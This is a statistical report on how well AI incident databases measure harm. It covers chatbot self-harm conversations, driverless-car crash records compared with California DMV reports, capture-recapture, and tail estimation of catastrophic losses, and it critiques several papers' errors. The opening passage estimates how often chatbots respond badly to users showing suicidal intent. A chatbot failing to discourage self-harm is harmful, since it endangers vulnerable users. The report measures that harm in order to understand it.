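Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the actual rate at which chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, a harm with 2 AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They needed to know in how many conversations American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many of those conversations were harmful. No source gave either number, so they estimated both, mostly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

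They first estimated that the number of weekly American users across all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all chatbots to estimate the exposure, which was about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied the exposure by the share of "undesired" responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's figures to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

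Harm per exposure was therefore 2.4/4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4/12 = 0.33 in 2025, a fall of 44%. (The paper prints the ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but the answer it gives, 0.55, is about right.) The direction and size of the trend depend entirely on what one counts:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
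| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Distinct individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The first four rows show how much duplicates and composite entries affect the counts. A composite entry describes a pattern or a whole population of users instead of one event. Three of the AIID's 12 incidents for 2025 were composites, and three were reports of safety tests that had elicited bad responses. The OECD's monitor, which can split one event into several if articles appear days apart, had 77 matches for that year. Three were left after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates.

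The last row looks like the most informative, but it contains no evidence from incidents. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure simply returns that share. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% they put in, and the 0.33 is an average of the three shares for 2025, weighted by use. The estimate also needs several assumptions:

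- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held in every week since January 2024.
- Americans use chatbots in the same way as ChatGPT's users worldwide.
- People who use other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so an error here does more damage in 2025.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
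- Users stay with the default model.
- OpenAI's response shares apply to ordinary conversations. The company measured them on "challenging" ones, so they probably overstate how often chatbots respond badly.

If the last assumption is wrong, 2.4 million and 4 million could both be far too high, but the downward trend would still be correct as long as responses to easier conversations improved in about the same proportion.

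Annual totals can also obscure a decline within the year. The same inputs give an average of about 200,000 harmful conversations a month in 2024, but fewer than 130,000 in December 2025. The total for 2025 was still higher because use had grown greatly before OpenAI introduced the better models. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that absolute harm was increasing. This is true of the annual totals, but their own assumptions imply that monthly harm had fallen below the 2024 average by the end of the period. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a year.

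The researchers allowed for each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating" (more exposure but less harm per conversation), 10% to "escalating" and 32% to "unclassifiable". It drew the errors in harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out. The more serious risk is an error in OpenAI's grading of its own models, which can't be checked using the incident databases.

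The 12 entries and the 4 million conversations count different things, so their ratio, 3 in a million, is not the reporting probability. The individual cases behind the entries mostly involve a suicide, self-harm or a lawsuit, while a harmful conversation may be one in which the chatbot gave a poor answer and the user was not injured. Few such conversations could have become an entry. Calculating the reporting probability would require the number of suicides and injuries in which a chatbot played a part, which nobody knows.

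### Bounding what the record leaves out

One way to handle unrecorded events is to calculate the range of values they allow instead of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose it for AI incident databases in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, and note that the range widens as the unreported share grows.

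An example shows how fast. Suppose 1% of recorded incidents are severe, and a fraction ρ of all incidents goes unrecorded. At one extreme none of the unrecorded incidents is severe, and at the other they all are, so the true severe share lies between

0.01 × (1 − ρ) and 0.01 × (1 − ρ) + ρ.

If 10% of incidents go unrecorded, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%. If 90% go unrecorded, the range is 0.1% to 90.1%, which is almost uninformative.

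The upper end of the range is implausible because severe incidents attract more attention than minor ones. If an analyst assumes that unrecorded incidents are no more likely to be severe than recorded ones, the range narrows to between 0.1% and 1%. That tenfold range is still wide, but an insurer could use it. However, the narrowing depends almost entirely on the assumption, which is much more plausible for train crashes than for covert misuse.

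The total number of incidents is harder to bound. The recorded count is a minimum once duplicates and false allegations are removed, but setting a maximum requires a defensible lower limit on the probability that an incident is reported. If that probability is between 1% and 10%, 12 distinct entries imply roughly 120 to 1,200 incidents, before allowing for chance variation in how many are reported.

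### Estimating the missing events from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, promises more. It estimates the number of events missing from every list from the overlap between the lists. With n₁ events on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two databases hold 200 incidents each and have 100 in common, so the first contains half of the second's incidents. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents that occurred, the first must contain about half of all incidents too, which puts the total at about 400. The two databases together hold 300 distinct incidents, so about 100 are missing from both.

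The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an event's presence on one must not make it more likely to be on the other. News-based databases clearly violate this. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened, the press covered 400 of them, and each database independently found half of those 400. The lists would have the same sizes and overlap as in the example, so the estimate would again be 400. That would be a good estimate of how many incidents the press covered, but only a fifth of the number that happened.

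Databases can also take incidents directly from each other. Agarwal and Nene found that another public collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), had submitted 25 incidents to the AIID. If the second database in the example copied 50 entries it lacked from the first, it would have 250 incidents and an overlap of 150. The estimate would fall to 333, even though the actual number of incidents had not changed.

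Missed matches between databases inflate the estimate, which is the opposite of the error from shared sources. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents. They joined records that shared an article link or an AIID number, then had language models judge which of the others described the same event. They told the models to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merger erases an incident. This is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture each missed match shrinks the overlap. With 80 recognised matches instead of 100, the estimate rises from 400 to 500. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

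With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. They still have to assume something about the events that appear on no list, and the data cannot test that assumption. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much this matters in a setting where the true total was known, the actions of AI agents as recorded by several incomplete logs. A 95% interval should contain the true total about 95% of the time, and Theodoro set 90% as the passing mark. In simulations with three logs, breaking one condition at a time gave these results:

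| Condition | How often the 95% interval held the true total | Likely counterpart in incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, records lost one by one | 95% | None |
| Matching by what happened, without exact identifiers | 89% and 40% in two environments | Different articles about one event |
| One record covering many actions | 76% | Composite entries |
| Records lost in blocks of 12 | 56% | A busy news week that crowds out AI stories |
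| A fifth more loss among actions invisible to one log | 19% | Diffuse harms that every list tends to miss |

The failures were not apparent from the results. In the last case, the interval was barely wider than when the method worked, so an analyst would have had no reason to distrust it. A wider interval fixed most of the problem caused by losing records in blocks, but to use it, the analyst has to know that records are lost that way.

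Theodoro also ran a live test in which logging components actually crashed. The interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded count as failures. This result depended on including a different kind of evidence, a record of the changes the agents' actions had left behind. With the two ordinary logs alone, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs.

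For AI incidents, a third database built from newspapers would add little. Hospital records, insurance claims or police complaints would be more useful, because people create them for reasons that have little to do with press interest. But if nobody records that AI was involved in an event, it will be missing from all of these lists of AI incidents, and measuring the overlap between them cannot reveal it.

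### Could a catastrophe go unreported?

Reporting filters do little to distort counts of sudden disasters that kill hundreds of people in public view. If an AI system crashed an airliner or caused a chemical plant to explode, the deaths would be known within hours, investigators would look for a cause, and the story would reach every database. A database can therefore miss 99% of minor harms and still include nearly all events of this kind. Because their reporting probability is close to 1, the bounds from the previous section still hold for them.

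AI incident databases can miss even a widely reported disaster if AI's part in it isn't visible. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to plan an attack, the main evidence might be in the AI company's logs, and investigators might never check them. Mengesha and colleagues note that authorities also suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

Four years without a recorded catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year if every catastrophe involving AI is recorded as such. If only a fraction q are, the bound rises to 0.75/q, which is 1.5 a year at q = 0.5 and 7.5 a year at q = 0.1. A rate of 7.5 a year would mean 30 catastrophes in four years with none attributed to AI. That is hard to believe for events that each kill more than 50 people, so the correction is probably small for visible disasters. It could grow if AI becomes a routine part of planning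 crimes and running infrastructure, because investigators may stop mentioning it. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat a kind of harm with no entries as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

The reply fails for diffuse harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms such as emotional dependence build up slowly and rarely produce a discrete event to report. Deaths can be just as hard to see if they are scattered. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, 500 more because of chatbots would raise the total by 1%, which a recession could also do. Each family might know only about its own case, and the databases might include only a dozen of the 500.

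Financial losses can go uncounted in the same way. Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI in 2025 involved $632 million in losses. If those complaints covered less than 63% of the losses in which AI played a part, the true total was over $1 billion, the amount California uses as its threshold, but it was spread over thousands of separate thefts.

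## Comparing an incident database with mandatory crash reports

Analysts can rarely measure what an incident database misses, because they have no fuller list to compare it with. Driverless cars in California are an exception. For years, companies testing them had ten days to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. They also had to report their test mileage. The DMV had received 915 collision reports by January 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

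Statisticians who study reliability have mined the AIID's text for factors associated with incidents, but they have used the DMV's data to model how often test drivers take over from the software, according to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025).

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID directly with mandatory crash reports. They found that, on the measures they chose, someone with only the AIID could not tell when the risk from driverless cars was rising or falling.

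### Turning entries into phases

The study used 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles, covered by 565 media reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. Of the 128 months, 73 had no incident and none had more than four.

The researchers first raised the counts for the last six months to correct for late reports. A log-normal curve fitted the reporting delays better than an exponential one. Under the log-normal curve, half of all delays are shorter than about 17 days, but a few last for years. About 77% of the incidents that eventually enter the AIID do so by the end of the year in which they happen, compared with 59% under the exponential curve.

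They then tried to correct for exposure using the DMV's mileage data, but had that data only for December 2020 to November 2024. The phase classification therefore uses raw counts for the earlier years.

The phases come from public health, where officials have to decide whether an outbreak is growing or under control before they have reliable case counts. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for AI harms. They use a simple rule to assign each month to a phase, based on its risk level (how many standard deviations the count is from the series' own average) and its trend over three months.

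| Phase | Meaning | Rule | AIID months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents observed | Count of zero | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents | Low and rising | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | Rising | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate | High, not rising | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents at a lower rate | Medium, not rising | 26 |
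| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent, minor incidents | Low, not rising | 0 |

These names imply much more than the data support. The average is about 0.6 incidents a month, so a month with one incident is 0.44 standard deviations above average and can never count as "rare" under the rule. In practice, "endemic" means that the press covered at least one incident that month.

### How far the two records agreed

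The researchers compared the AIID with the DMV's collision reports from January 2019 onwards, and found almost no agreement.

| Measure | Result | Expected if unrelated | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of monthly counts | 0.123 | 0 | 1 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 | Slightly above 0 | 1 |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3% | 9.7% | 100% |
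| Cohen's kappa | 0.062 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes in the DMV series also found in the AIID | 2 of 5 | About 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A correlation of 0.123 means one series accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late news coverage might have hidden a closer relationship, so the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The correlation was strongest at a two-month lag, but it was still not statistically significant.

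Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The rules capped kappa at 0.40, because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared and the DMV series had no months in the matching phase, so at most 39 months could agree. The phases matched in 13 of those 39 months, where chance would give about eight. That agreement is still weak, but it isn't quite the complete absence of information that the paper describes.

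For the last measure, an algorithm divided each series into periods with different averages. It found five changes in the DMV series and three in the AIID series, with changes in February 2021 and November 2024 appearing in both. All the dates are multiples of five months from the start, which suggests that the software checked only every fifth month. If so, three changes placed at random among those months would match at least two of the five about a quarter of the time.

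The records diverged after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023. The DMV's list has no Cruise collisions after that month. In the AIID, average monthly incidents were higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the difference was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage.

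### The trend per mile

For December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID lists 39 incidents over 23.4 million test miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The DMV lists about 490 collisions for the same period, or 21 per million miles. The paper notes that the AIID's rate is comparable to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but warns that the two count different things. The DMV's rate is 13 times higher than the AIID's for the same cars and miles, so the similarity between the AIID and human rates means little.

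The number of AIID incidents stayed flat over these four years while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues infer that wider deployment, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. If the fall is real, it is large, about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the period. But the p-value is 0.274, so a trend at least this steep in either direction would appear 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.019.

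The mileage is also incomplete. The DMV's requirements covered cars with testing permits but not those with deployment permits, which commercial services use, according to *AB 3061* (2024), an analysis of a proposed reporting law by the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026), but that total excludes commercial robotaxi miles. Adding the missing miles would lower the later rates most, so the true decline may have been steeper. The researchers' inference could well be right, but their regression does not establish it.

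### Errors in the paper

The paper gives the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months, but that period has only 74. Eighty-five months from January 2019 would end in January 2026. The paper reports analysing 793 collisions, which is closer to the DMV's count up to January 2026 (about 787) than to its count up to February 2025 (about 670), so the later end date seems more likely. In that case, the last 11 months compare DMV collisions with an AIID series that had already ended. If the other months kept their phases, dropping those 11 would raise the phase agreement only from 15.3% to 17.6%.

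The paper also says that the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions a month, but later says that every month had at least one. The DMV's list has no collisions for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023. Correcting this error could add at most three months of agreement between the database and the DMV's list.

The published phases also don't match the paper's stated method. The paper sets the boundary for "high" risk at 0.3 standard deviations above average. In its sensitivity test, that boundary puts 30% of months in the "endemic, unmitigated" phase, but the published table has 10%, which matches a boundary of 0.5. Moving the boundary changes the label of all 26 "mitigated" months, and therefore any conclusion about whether the industry has the problem under control.

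Two analyses of the long-run trend also disagree. One finds that AIID incidents rose by 0.006 a month from 2014 to 2025, with a p-value of 0.775, which the paper calls flat. The other finds a significant rise in the same data, with a p-value of 0.007. The paper attributes the difference partly to their different units of time, but changing units cannot change a p-value. Given how much the monthly counts vary, a slope of 0.006 should have a p-value below 0.01, so the 0.775 is probably a mistake and the count probably did rise.

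None of these errors would turn near-chance agreement into good agreement. They do make the study a poor source for exact figures.

### Whether experts did better

In the abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Abraham and colleagues say that expert reading of the AIID recovers boundaries that the statistics miss. The experts identified three turning points from the incident reports:

- February 2016, when a Waymo car collided with a bus, marking the arrival of driverless-car risk in California.
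- June 2022, when a Cruise car was in a crash with several injuries, marking that company's deployment there.
- October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company left the market.

According to the paper, this sequence identified two of the most important changes in the DMV series. But the paper doesn't describe a panel separate from its authors, blinding, or a rule set in advance for how close a date had to be to count as a match. The DMV series changed in December 2021, six months before the experts' second-to-last date, and in August 2023, two months before their last. If dates within six months count as a match, about 76% of the months between January 2019 and February 2025 match one of the five changes, and two dates picked at random would both match 57% of the time.

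The DMV's list also contradicts parts of the experts' account. It includes ten California collisions before the one in February 2016. Cruise was involved in more than half of the collisions listed for 2019, three years before the experts' account places its arrival. The list also has about 93 collisions in the six months before June 2022 but only 59 in the six months that began then, although deployment was accelerating according to the experts' account. That drop may be partly artificial, since Cruise did not have to report collisions involving its commercial cars. October 2023 is the date that fits the list best, but Cruise's suspension was in the news, so no database was needed to learn of it.

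The experts also had cleaner data. They excluded incidents outside California, and they excluded Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car. The 75 incidents in the statistical analysis include both kinds. Nobody ran the algorithm on the filtered entries, so the effect of expert judgment cannot be separated from the effect of removing irrelevant cases.

People who know the industry may interpret sparse records better than an algorithm does. To test this, researchers could ask experts who have not seen the DMV data to date the changes using AIID entries, and ask a second group to date the same changes without the AIID. The difference between the groups would show what the database adds to what experts already know.

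### Deepfakes, where no official record exists

Abraham and colleagues applied a similar method to 296 deepfake incidents, covered by 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used stars on eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for exposure. They halved each star's weight every 24 months. Stars show interest among GitHub users, but a fraud ring can use a commercial service without affecting them.

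The researchers then used a regression to predict monthly incidents from a curved time trend, Google searches for "deepfake" and this index. They treated incidents beyond the prediction as excess risk. They found a break in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. For the next 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean, and they concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic.

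The date of the break is uncertain. The main analysis, which assumes that stars lose half their weight in 24 months, puts it in September 2021, but half-lives of 6 and 12 months put it in February 2022. The researchers link the break to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, yet according to their appendix, Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023. In a finer division of the series, excess risk first rises clearly above the average in January 2023 and is back near it from February 2025, even though incidents had reached a record 13.2 a month. The researchers acknowledge that the risk may really have fallen, or that stars may have grown faster than incidents.

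The paper also reports that an August 2020 change in TikTok's policy significantly reduced risk, with a p-value of 0.002. The test compared the three months before the change with the three months after. At the time, the AIID was recording about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so one or two incidents could have produced the result.

Abraham and colleagues defend the overall finding by noting that the shift from a dormant to an endemic phase persists when they change their settings. This shows that the result does not depend on a particular setting, but not that it is correct. Their main conclusions about driverless cars were also stable across settings, yet those phases barely agreed with the phases from the DMV reports. Deepfakes have no official series that could reveal the same problem.

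### What the mismatch implies for serious crashes

The DMV's total counts a scraped bumper the same as a death. The AIID relies mostly on the press, which ignores most scraped bumpers, so the records' different purposes partly explain a low correlation between the AIID and the DMV's total.

Suppose a database picks up a share p of all collisions, and that this share does not vary from month to month. The expected correlation between its monthly count and the official one is roughly

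r = √(pV / (pV + (1 − p)M)),

where M is the average of the official monthly counts and V is their variance. On the DMV's list, M is about 9 and V about 23. The AIID had roughly one incident for every 13 official collisions, so p is about 8%, and a random sample of that size would have a correlation of about 0.42. The observed 0.123 is clearly lower, so the AIID does not behave like a random sample of California's collisions.

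A database that captured all of the most serious 1% of collisions and no others would have an expected correlation with the DMV's total of only about 0.16, hardly higher than the AIID's. The study's result is therefore strong evidence against using the AIID to track ordinary collisions, but very little evidence of how well it captures serious ones.

The researchers could not settle this with the AIID's severity ratings. No driverless-car incident has a "severe" rating in the field they used, although the AIID includes the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The field appears to measure national-security impact rather than physical injury.

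The AIID includes one very serious crash that is missing from the DMV's list. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The AIID records this as Incident 726, but the DMV's list has only two Cruise collisions for that month, dated 6 and 27 October. The crash is probably missing because the car was operating commercially, outside the testing rules. The same gap may help explain why listed collisions fell from about 150 in 2022 to 100 in 2024, while Waymo was expanding its commercial service.

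A list of collisions also leaves out harms that involve no collision. A paper from the California State Assembly describes 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic in San Francisco, sometimes for hours. California has since closed much of this gap. Since April 2026, the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) have also required commercial fleets to report their mileage, any cars that become stuck, and any collisions, with a first collision report due within five days.

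A more relevant test would use these reports to list every crash with a death or serious injury and check how many are in the AIID. The test would not need many crashes. If there were 20 and the AIID had all of them, the 95% lower bound on the probability that it includes such a crash would be 86%.

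## Estimating catastrophic severity from smaller incidents

Like AI researchers, people who study floods and earthquakes have few catastrophes to count, so they use smaller events to estimate how often large ones will happen. The sizes of ordinary floods often follow a smooth curve, which an engineer with 50 years of river records can extend to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 200 years. If AI incidents followed such a curve, researchers could use a few hundred losses of $1 million or more to estimate how often to expect a loss of $1 billion.

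### Extending the curve

The standard technique is called peaks over threshold. The analyst chooses a threshold u and discards every event below it, because small events may follow a different pattern from large ones. The next step is to fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the excesses, which are the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed u. The analyst then extends the curve to the size of interest. Under this distribution, the probability that a loss above u also exceeds some larger amount x is

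P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ their shape. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum size. If it is zero, the probability falls exponentially, so very large losses are extremely unlikely. If it is positive, the probability falls much more slowly, as a power of the size.

The reason for using this curve is that it is the only shape the excesses can settle into as the threshold rises, as Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. But this result doesn't determine how high the threshold has to be. Setting it too low lets ordinary events dominate the fit, which may then be wrong for extreme ones, while setting it too high leaves too few events to fit.

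When ξ is positive, analysts often describe the severity tail by its tail index, α = 1/ξ. In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution, the formula becomes

P(X > x | X > u) = (u/x)^α.

A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 2, one in 100 losses above the threshold is more than ten times the threshold. With an index of 1, the share is one in ten, and with an index of 0.5, it is almost one in three.

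If the index is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean, because larger losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. The average of the recorded losses then never settles on a fixed value, however many there are, because a new loss can always be large enough to push it up substantially.

Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world, but capping them makes the average depend on the cap. With a threshold of $1 million and a tail index of 0.7, the average loss is $24 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and $208 million if the limit is $1 trillion. An insurer who used that average to set premiums would be basing them mostly on a guess about the largest possible loss.

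### How precise is the answer?

Suppose a database contains 100 AI-related losses above $1 million, whose sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an estimated index of 1. The estimated chance that such a loss exceeds $1 billion, the financial threshold in California's law, is (1/1,000)^1, or 1 in 1,000.

The standard error of the index is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 losses it is 0.1, so the 95% interval for the index is 1 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.80 to 1.20. Because the index is an exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect on the probability. The highest and lowest probabilities in the interval differ by a factor of

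1,000^(2 × 1.96 × α/√k).

| Losses above the threshold | Standard error | 95% interval for the index | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 260 | about 15 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 48 | about 430 |

If losses above $1 million occur 20 times a year and the analyst has one year of data, the central estimate is one billion-dollar loss every 50 years. The interval runs from one every two and a half years to one every thousand years.

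Narrowing the range to a factor of two would take about 1,500 losses above the threshold. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of a sample. The AIID has about 1,800 incidents, so that would be 18 to 90 events, which would place the database between the two rows of the table at best. The estimate would also need a dollar figure for each loss.

Shorter extrapolations are much more precise. With the same 20 losses, the range for events ten times the threshold spans a factor of about 7.5. All these intervals are too narrow, since they assume that the tail is exactly Pareto and the analyst chose the right threshold.

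### The probability of an attack the size of 9/11

Terrorism is a good test of the method because researchers have long kept databases of attacks and measure severity in deaths. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate the probability that at least one would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They removed that attack before fitting the tail of the severity distribution, so the largest remaining event had about 500 deaths.

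The paper's main model was a power law, the discrete version of the Pareto distribution, for attacks with at least ten deaths. The estimated tail index was 1.4 (the paper reports the density exponent, 2.4, which is always one higher). In a rough calculation, the chance that such an attack reaches the size of 9/11 is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. There were about 1,000 of these attacks, so the expected number as large as 9/11 is 0.38 and the chance of at least one is 32%.

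Clauset and Woodard did this on 10,000 random resamples of the data, to allow for uncertainty in the index, and got an average probability of 30%. Letting the threshold vary too raised the estimate to 35%. They also tried two other curves, a stretched exponential and a log-normal, which fitted the data about equally well but gave lower probabilities. They concluded that the chance was between 11% and 35%, so 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

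The journal published six responses, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the same data at three thresholds. The last three rows below show their results.

| Tail model | Threshold (deaths) | Attacks in the tail | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
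|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 | 994 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law | Estimated from the data | Varies | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 994 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 994 | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Generalized Pareto | 10 | 853 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
| Generalized Pareto | 50 | 102 | 1% | 0% to 7% |
| Generalized Pareto | 100 | 33 | About 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

At the highest threshold, the estimated ξ is slightly negative, which would mean that attacks have a maximum size. Reich and Porter asked whether there were really 853 events comparable to 9/11. They compared the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States. Thunderstorms cause most rain there, but tropical storms cause most of the extremes, and data on thunderstorms provide little information about tropical storms.

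Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives. A single power law gave a 37% chance that one of them would reach the size of 9/11, but it fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks poorly. When Mohler fitted a separate slope to attacks with more than 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves can overfit, especially when a high threshold leaves few events. They also preferred the power law because researchers had proposed mechanisms that would produce it. Reich and Porter acknowledged that the power law's estimates change much less with the threshold. This stability is only partly reassuring, because a curve with a single parameter has little room to change. The 33 attacks that killed more than 100 people are too few to show which side is right.

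The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. The 90% intervals worked well in four of six set-ups, but in the other two they contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

Forecasting adds uncertainty about how many attacks there will be. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard's estimated probabilities ranged from 4%, assuming a log-normal tail and 400 deadly attacks a year, to 94%, assuming a power law and 10,000 a year. White (2013) used the assassination of American presidents to illustrate the danger of relying on past frequencies. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster that year would have predicted none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those 40 years would have predicted five in the twentieth century,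 but there was one.

The distribution of severity can be fairly stable even when the frequency of events is not, which favours the method. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, yet the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. But even with 40 years of data and about 1,000 attacks in the tail, defensible choices produced estimates ranging from nearly zero to 35%. Those estimates were enough for a reasonable argument about whether 9/11 was an outlier, but an insurer would struggle to set a premium from them.

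### Severity scores for AI incidents

AI incident databases rarely give losses in a common unit. The MIT tracker's severity scores are the closest substitute. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's June 2026 data, which covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings, one for each combination of ten types of harm (such as physical and financial) and three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred). The ratings run from 1 to 5, with 0 for no recorded severity, and MIT treats 4 and above as "severe or catastrophic".

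Few incidents have the top rating of 5. For direct financial harm, 10 of the 1,498 do, while 1,166 have a 1. A 1 often seems to mean no harm at all. For example, the incident in which YouTube Kids showed inappropriate videos has a 1 for direct physical harm. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed over 300 people but have only a 4 for direct physical harm. The number of top ratings therefore can't be used as a count of events above California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

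Giudici and colleagues measured how concentrated the severity ratings are for each type of harm, rather than fitting a tail. They found the highest concentration in environmental harm, followed by harm to infrastructure and property. They suggest that these categories may deserve closer attention, but warn that a high concentration does not by itself mean greater severity. Their index is high whenever most incidents have the same rating, even if that rating is the lowest. Environmental harm scores 0.461, and the formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same rating on all three pathways. Their separate measure of how far ratings lean towards the severe end ranks environmental harm last. Its high concentration therefore mostly reflects how rarely AI incidents in the database harm the environment.

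They are also right not to treat the ratings as amounts, because a tail index depends on how much larger a 5 is than a 4. Suppose the number of incidents at or above each rating falls tenfold with every step. The same scores are then compatible with very different tails:

| Each step up means a loss | Implied tail index | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times larger | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
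| 10 times larger | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 times larger | 0.5 | 1 in 32 |

The scale also stops at 5. An event that killed 1,000 people and one that killed a million could both get a 5, so the ratings don't record the sizes of the largest events, which matter most for the fit.

Raters also disagree about the scores. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, was 0.31. MIT reports that several language models matched or exceeded this figure when compared with the experts' agreed ratings, but that level of agreement is low. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and MIT chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, not to test agreement about the most severe harms.

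Rating errors can make a tail look heavier than it is, because there are many more minor incidents to misclassify than severe ones. Suppose 1,000 incidents deserve a severity rating of 3 and ten deserve a 4 or more. If raters wrongly move 2% of the 3s up and 20% of the more severe incidents down to 3, the record will show 28 incidents at 4 or above, which is 2.8 times the true number. An analyst who used that record and assumed that incidents become rarer at the same rate with each step would overestimate the chance of an event three steps above 3 by a factor of 2.8³, or about 22.

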